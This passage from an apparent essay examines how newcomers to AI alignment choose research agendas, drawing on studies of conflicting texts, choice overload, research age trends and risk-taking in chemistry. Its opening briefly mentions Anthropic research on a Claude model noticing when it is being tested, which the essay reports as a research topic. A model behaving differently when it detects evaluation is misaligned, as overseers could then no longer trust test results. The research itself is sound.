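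Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this view into a plan for the team, which had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making very capable AI go well, choose those that suited its skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real aim. It also called on researchers who shared its goals to do the same. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying how a Claude model reacts when it can tell it is being tested. Steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs, worked better than more complex methods.

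A fellow who finished MATS in March 2024 might have planned to spend several years reverse-engineering models. Sixteen months later, Nanda had largely given up on that aim. Much of what the fellow had learned would still be useful, since probes and steering also work on activations and careful experimental habits carry over. But their original reason for choosing the agenda might no longer hold. A fellow with a theory of change could check whether Nanda's argument applied to their own project, while one who had joined because the tutorials were good would have to rely on someone else's judgment again.

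Nanda's team has deliberately made its work more legible. A proxy task gives researchers a score, which might have exposed the problem with the Eiffel Tower result sooner. But a team that judges itself this way may drop ideas whose value nobody can test yet. One reader of the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled if limited to plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda would probably answer that there isn't enough time, because he expects competition to push companies into releasing human-level AI before anyone could finish the more ambitious project.

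## What studies of other research fields can add

Alignment programmes have surveyed their fellows, but none is known to have randomly assigned them different readings. Educational psychologists have done this with students, and consumer researchers have varied how many options people choose from. Economists and sociologists have used large sets of records to study scientists' choices. None of this research covers the choice of an alignment agenda, so how much each result helps depends on how similar the situation studied is to that choice.

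### Texts that contradict each other

The closest thing to a test of conflicting guides is an experiment on climate change. In *Can Multiple Texts Prompt Causal Thinking?* (2022), Danielson, Sinatra and colleagues had 150 university students read a short text on how people are warming the climate. Some, chosen at random, also read an agreeing text about the harm that warming does. The others read a conflicting text that explained climate change by the sun and other natural causes. Students with the agreeing texts went from 46% on a test before reading to 64% on a test afterwards, while those with the conflicting texts went from 49% to 53%.

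This is weaker evidence that conflict slows learning than it looks, because the two groups took different final tests, each about what followed from that group's own pair of texts. The questions were true or false, so a student could get about half of them right by guessing. The first test was multiple choice and covered general knowledge of the subject, so the rise in scores isn't a clean measure of learning either. The main comparison also implies about 155 students, which is more than the paper reports took part.

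The essays are easier to compare, because every student had to summarise what they had read. Of the students with agreeing texts, 65% clearly concluded that people cause climate change, compared with 22% of those with conflicting texts. That question had a right answer, so students who hesitated missed it. But a newcomer who reads two contradictory accounts of alignment and can't say which is right may have understood both.

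Danielson and colleagues also asked students how they felt after each text. Both groups reported very little positive or negative emotion, and they didn't differ measurably in either. But the students, unlike Nanda, didn't have to plan a career around the answer.

*Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents* (Schoor, Rouet and Britt, 2022) reports an experiment on whether contradictions take longer to read. In it, 160 students at a German university wrote overviews of topics such as whether sweeteners are safe. For eight of the topics, each student read two short texts by experts, which agreed on half of the topics and contradicted each other on the rest. The researchers had predicted that students would spend longer on the contradictory pairs. Students who imagined they were preparing a podcast spent an average of 106 seconds on the contradictory pairs and 104 on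 the agreeing pairs. Those who imagined they were writing for a professor spent an average of 122 and 119 seconds, respectively.

So the contradiction itself slowed the students by two or three seconds. But they had only two texts on each topic and could hand in an overview that left the matter open. A newcomer to alignment who notices a contradiction can look for a third essay to settle it, then a fourth, and this search could take months even if each essay takes no longer to read.

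Several experiments have found that conflict between accounts helps readers. In one described by Schoor and colleagues, undergraduates read short news reports in which two people either agreed or disagreed about something important, such as what caused a fire. When the two disagreed, students looked back more often at who had said what, and remembered it better. In Braasch and Braten's model of this effect, readers who can't reconcile two claims can still make sense of them by keeping track of who holds which. A newcomer who does this is well prepared to ask Soares and his critics the right questions.

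Remembering who disagrees is only part of understanding a disagreement. In another experiment that Schoor and colleagues review, students were better at connecting evidence and main ideas across texts that agreed than across texts that conflicted. With conflicting texts, they had particular trouble stating how the main ideas were related, for example with a word like "however". Newcomers need this skill to tell whether two accounts of alignment differ over words, priorities or facts.

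Maier and Richter report that learners with strong prior beliefs tend to form a one-sided picture of a scientific controversy because they better understand the texts they agree with. This is a reason to introduce newcomers to rival accounts early. A MATS fellow who hears the case against interpretability after a year of wanting to work on it may take in less of the argument than a beginner would.

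Training may reduce this bias. In Abendroth and Richter (2020), people who were taught to watch for it then understood texts on both sides about equally well. The two experiments had only 39 and 53 participants, some of whom received ordinary reading training for comparison. But a course could easily try something similar in a one-hour session on how to read an essay one disagrees with.

### Long lists of options

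A list of 70 research agendas might make newcomers put off choosing even if everyone agreed about what alignment is. People with too many options postpone a decision or are less happy with what they choose, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known study, from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered supermarket shoppers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of shoppers at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one.

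*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment by Iyengar and Lepper that is closer to choosing a research project. College students could write an essay on a topic from a list of either 6 or 30. Of the students given the short list, 74% handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those given the long list. The essays from the short list were also better.

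Other researchers have often failed to find the effect. When Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, the number of jams made almost no difference. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large sets 34. The average effect of the larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations towards overload (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

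An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, which is a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within

0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.35

or from about −0.67 to 0.71. A long list would then help noticeably in some situations and do noticeable harm in others. The real range is probably narrower, because most of the variation disappeared when the researchers removed the twelve most extreme results.

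Long lists seem likely to harm newcomers to alignment. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people benefited from having more options if they knew the subject or already knew what they wanted, and a newcomer usually has neither advantage. In one experiment they reviewed, people choosing from 30 pencils were less satisfied than people choosing from 6 when the pencils differed in six respects, but not when they differed in only one. Research agendas differ in many respects, including their assumptions, methods, job prospects and the mathematics they need.

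Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, analysed a larger collection of 99 results and 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. The overall effect was significant once they accounted for conditions such as how hard the task was and how unsure people were of their preferences. Misuraca and colleagues add two more conditions, time pressure and having to justify one's choice to others. An applicant to MATS could face both, because they have a deadline and may have to explain a theory of change.

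These experiments give some support to the claim that newcomers start more slowly, but only because the list of options is long, whether or not the accounts conflict. A single agreed guide that listed 70 agendas could cause the same overload. The experiments also leave out the hardest parts of choosing an agenda, which are knowing what makes one good and finding out whether you chose well. Shoppers know that jam should taste good, and they can judge their choice as soon as they eat it.

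Misuraca and colleagues note that overload was milder when researchers sorted a large set of options into groups, and that groups labelled "A" and "B" worked as well as groups with informative names. Dividing the field into four course units might therefore get newcomers to choose sooner, even if the units were arbitrary and didn't help them choose better.

### The growing time before people contribute

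People in older sciences also start later than they once did, and disagreement isn't the usual explanation. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so people study for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in teams. In a 2005 version, Jones drew six predictions from this idea and found that data on individual inventors were consistent with all of them.

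In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. According to the abstract, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011), the average age at which they produced their noted innovations rose by six years over the twentieth century. The later start was closely related to the age at which people finished their doctorates. They didn't make up for it by being more productive after early middle age.

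These findings are about exceptional people and a century in which much else changed. They suggest that researchers don't make up time lost at the start, which makes any delay in alignment more serious. But six years is a fifth of a thirty-year research career, while three months spent comparing agendas is less than 1%.

Jones's explanation for the delay, that newcomers must first master accumulated knowledge, fits alignment poorly. The field has little settled knowledge, and Akash and Larsen thought newcomers could get near its frontier in six months to a year. If accumulated knowledge were the only cause of delay, alignment would be one of the quicker fields to enter.

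Rival accounts could burden newcomers much as accumulated knowledge does, because someone who tries to learn ten agendas can spend months on them even if none has produced much that everyone accepts. Newcomers could avoid most of this work by specialising at once, as Jones's inventors do. But a newcomer who specialises in sparse coding can't trust that someone else is working on the other parts of the problem, as specialists in an older field usually can, because alignment researchers don't agree on what the parts are. Jones's data can't show whether this disagreement slows alignment researchers down, since the inventors weren't choosing between rival accounts of what they were trying to do.

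### Safe and risky problems in chemistry

The largest body of evidence on drift comes from biomedical chemistry. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used the abstracts of nearly 6.5 million papers, each tagged with the chemicals it dealt with, and counted a link between any two chemicals that appeared in the same paper. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated links already published. Another 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

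This mix barely changed in 25 years, although untried links between known chemicals rose from 22 to 188 for every known link between 1983 and 2008. Many of the untried links were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were increasingly focusing on what they already knew.

They then asked whether riskier work is worth the risk, measuring reward by citations from other papers. A project's expected reward is its chance of leading to a paper multiplied by the average number of citations such papers get. A project with a new link does at least as well as a safe one if its chance of leading to a paper is at least 76% (8.38 / 11.00) of the safe project's.

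| Type of project | Average citations | Chance of success needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 76% |
| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If 80% of safe projects lead to a paper, say, then 61% of projects with a new link would have to do so to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are very unlikely to succeed that often, so a scientist who wants citations should choose safe ones. They had to judge this success rate because failed projects left no paper to count.

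Leaving out failed projects also makes scientists look more cautious than they are. Suppose, for simplicity, that each link is a separate project and that risky projects, which try new links, are published half as often as safe ones. New links make up 14.2% of published links, so they would make up about 25% of all attempts. Part of the apparent preference for safe work would then come from the same selection that Wentworth describes.

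These results support the idea that researchers favour work with dependable output. But they count against blaming conflicting accounts for that preference, since chemists largely agree on their methods and on what a good result looks like. Career incentives may be enough to explain it. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the example of a young researcher who has to publish often and so chooses incremental experiments. This is plausible, but Foster and colleagues pooled each year's papers, so they didn't compare younger scientists with older ones.

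Risky work in chemistry also differs from work whose success is hard to show. A chemist who tests a new compound takes a risk, but if the compound works, other chemists can see that. In alignment, the first test for a newly recognised danger could be novel and produce a clear score within weeks. It would count as risky under Foster and colleagues' method, but Wentworth might call it streetlighting.

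Some scientists take risks even when the expected citations don't make up for them. Foster and colleagues found that papers by the winners of 137 prizes contained more new chemicals and new links than the typical paper. They think the hope of exceptional recognition explains why scientists take as many risks as they do. That hope would motivate alignment researchers only if they expected others to recognise a success. A newcomer who solved a problem that Soares considers central might impress nobody in the other camps. Conflicting accounts could therefore encourage drift by making hard problems less rewarding, even if everyone knew which problems were hard. Nobody seems to have tested this.

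Drift at the start matters more if people stay where they begin. Boleslaw Szymanski and his co-authors used published articles to track how scientists' interests changed over their careers, and found that fewer scientists had made larger changes, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns with three distinctive features* (2017). People may stay because they chose well or because moving is hard, and Szymanski stresses how hard it is to move between disciplines. Moving between alignment agendas should usually be easier, since many skills carry over, as they did for Nanda's team.
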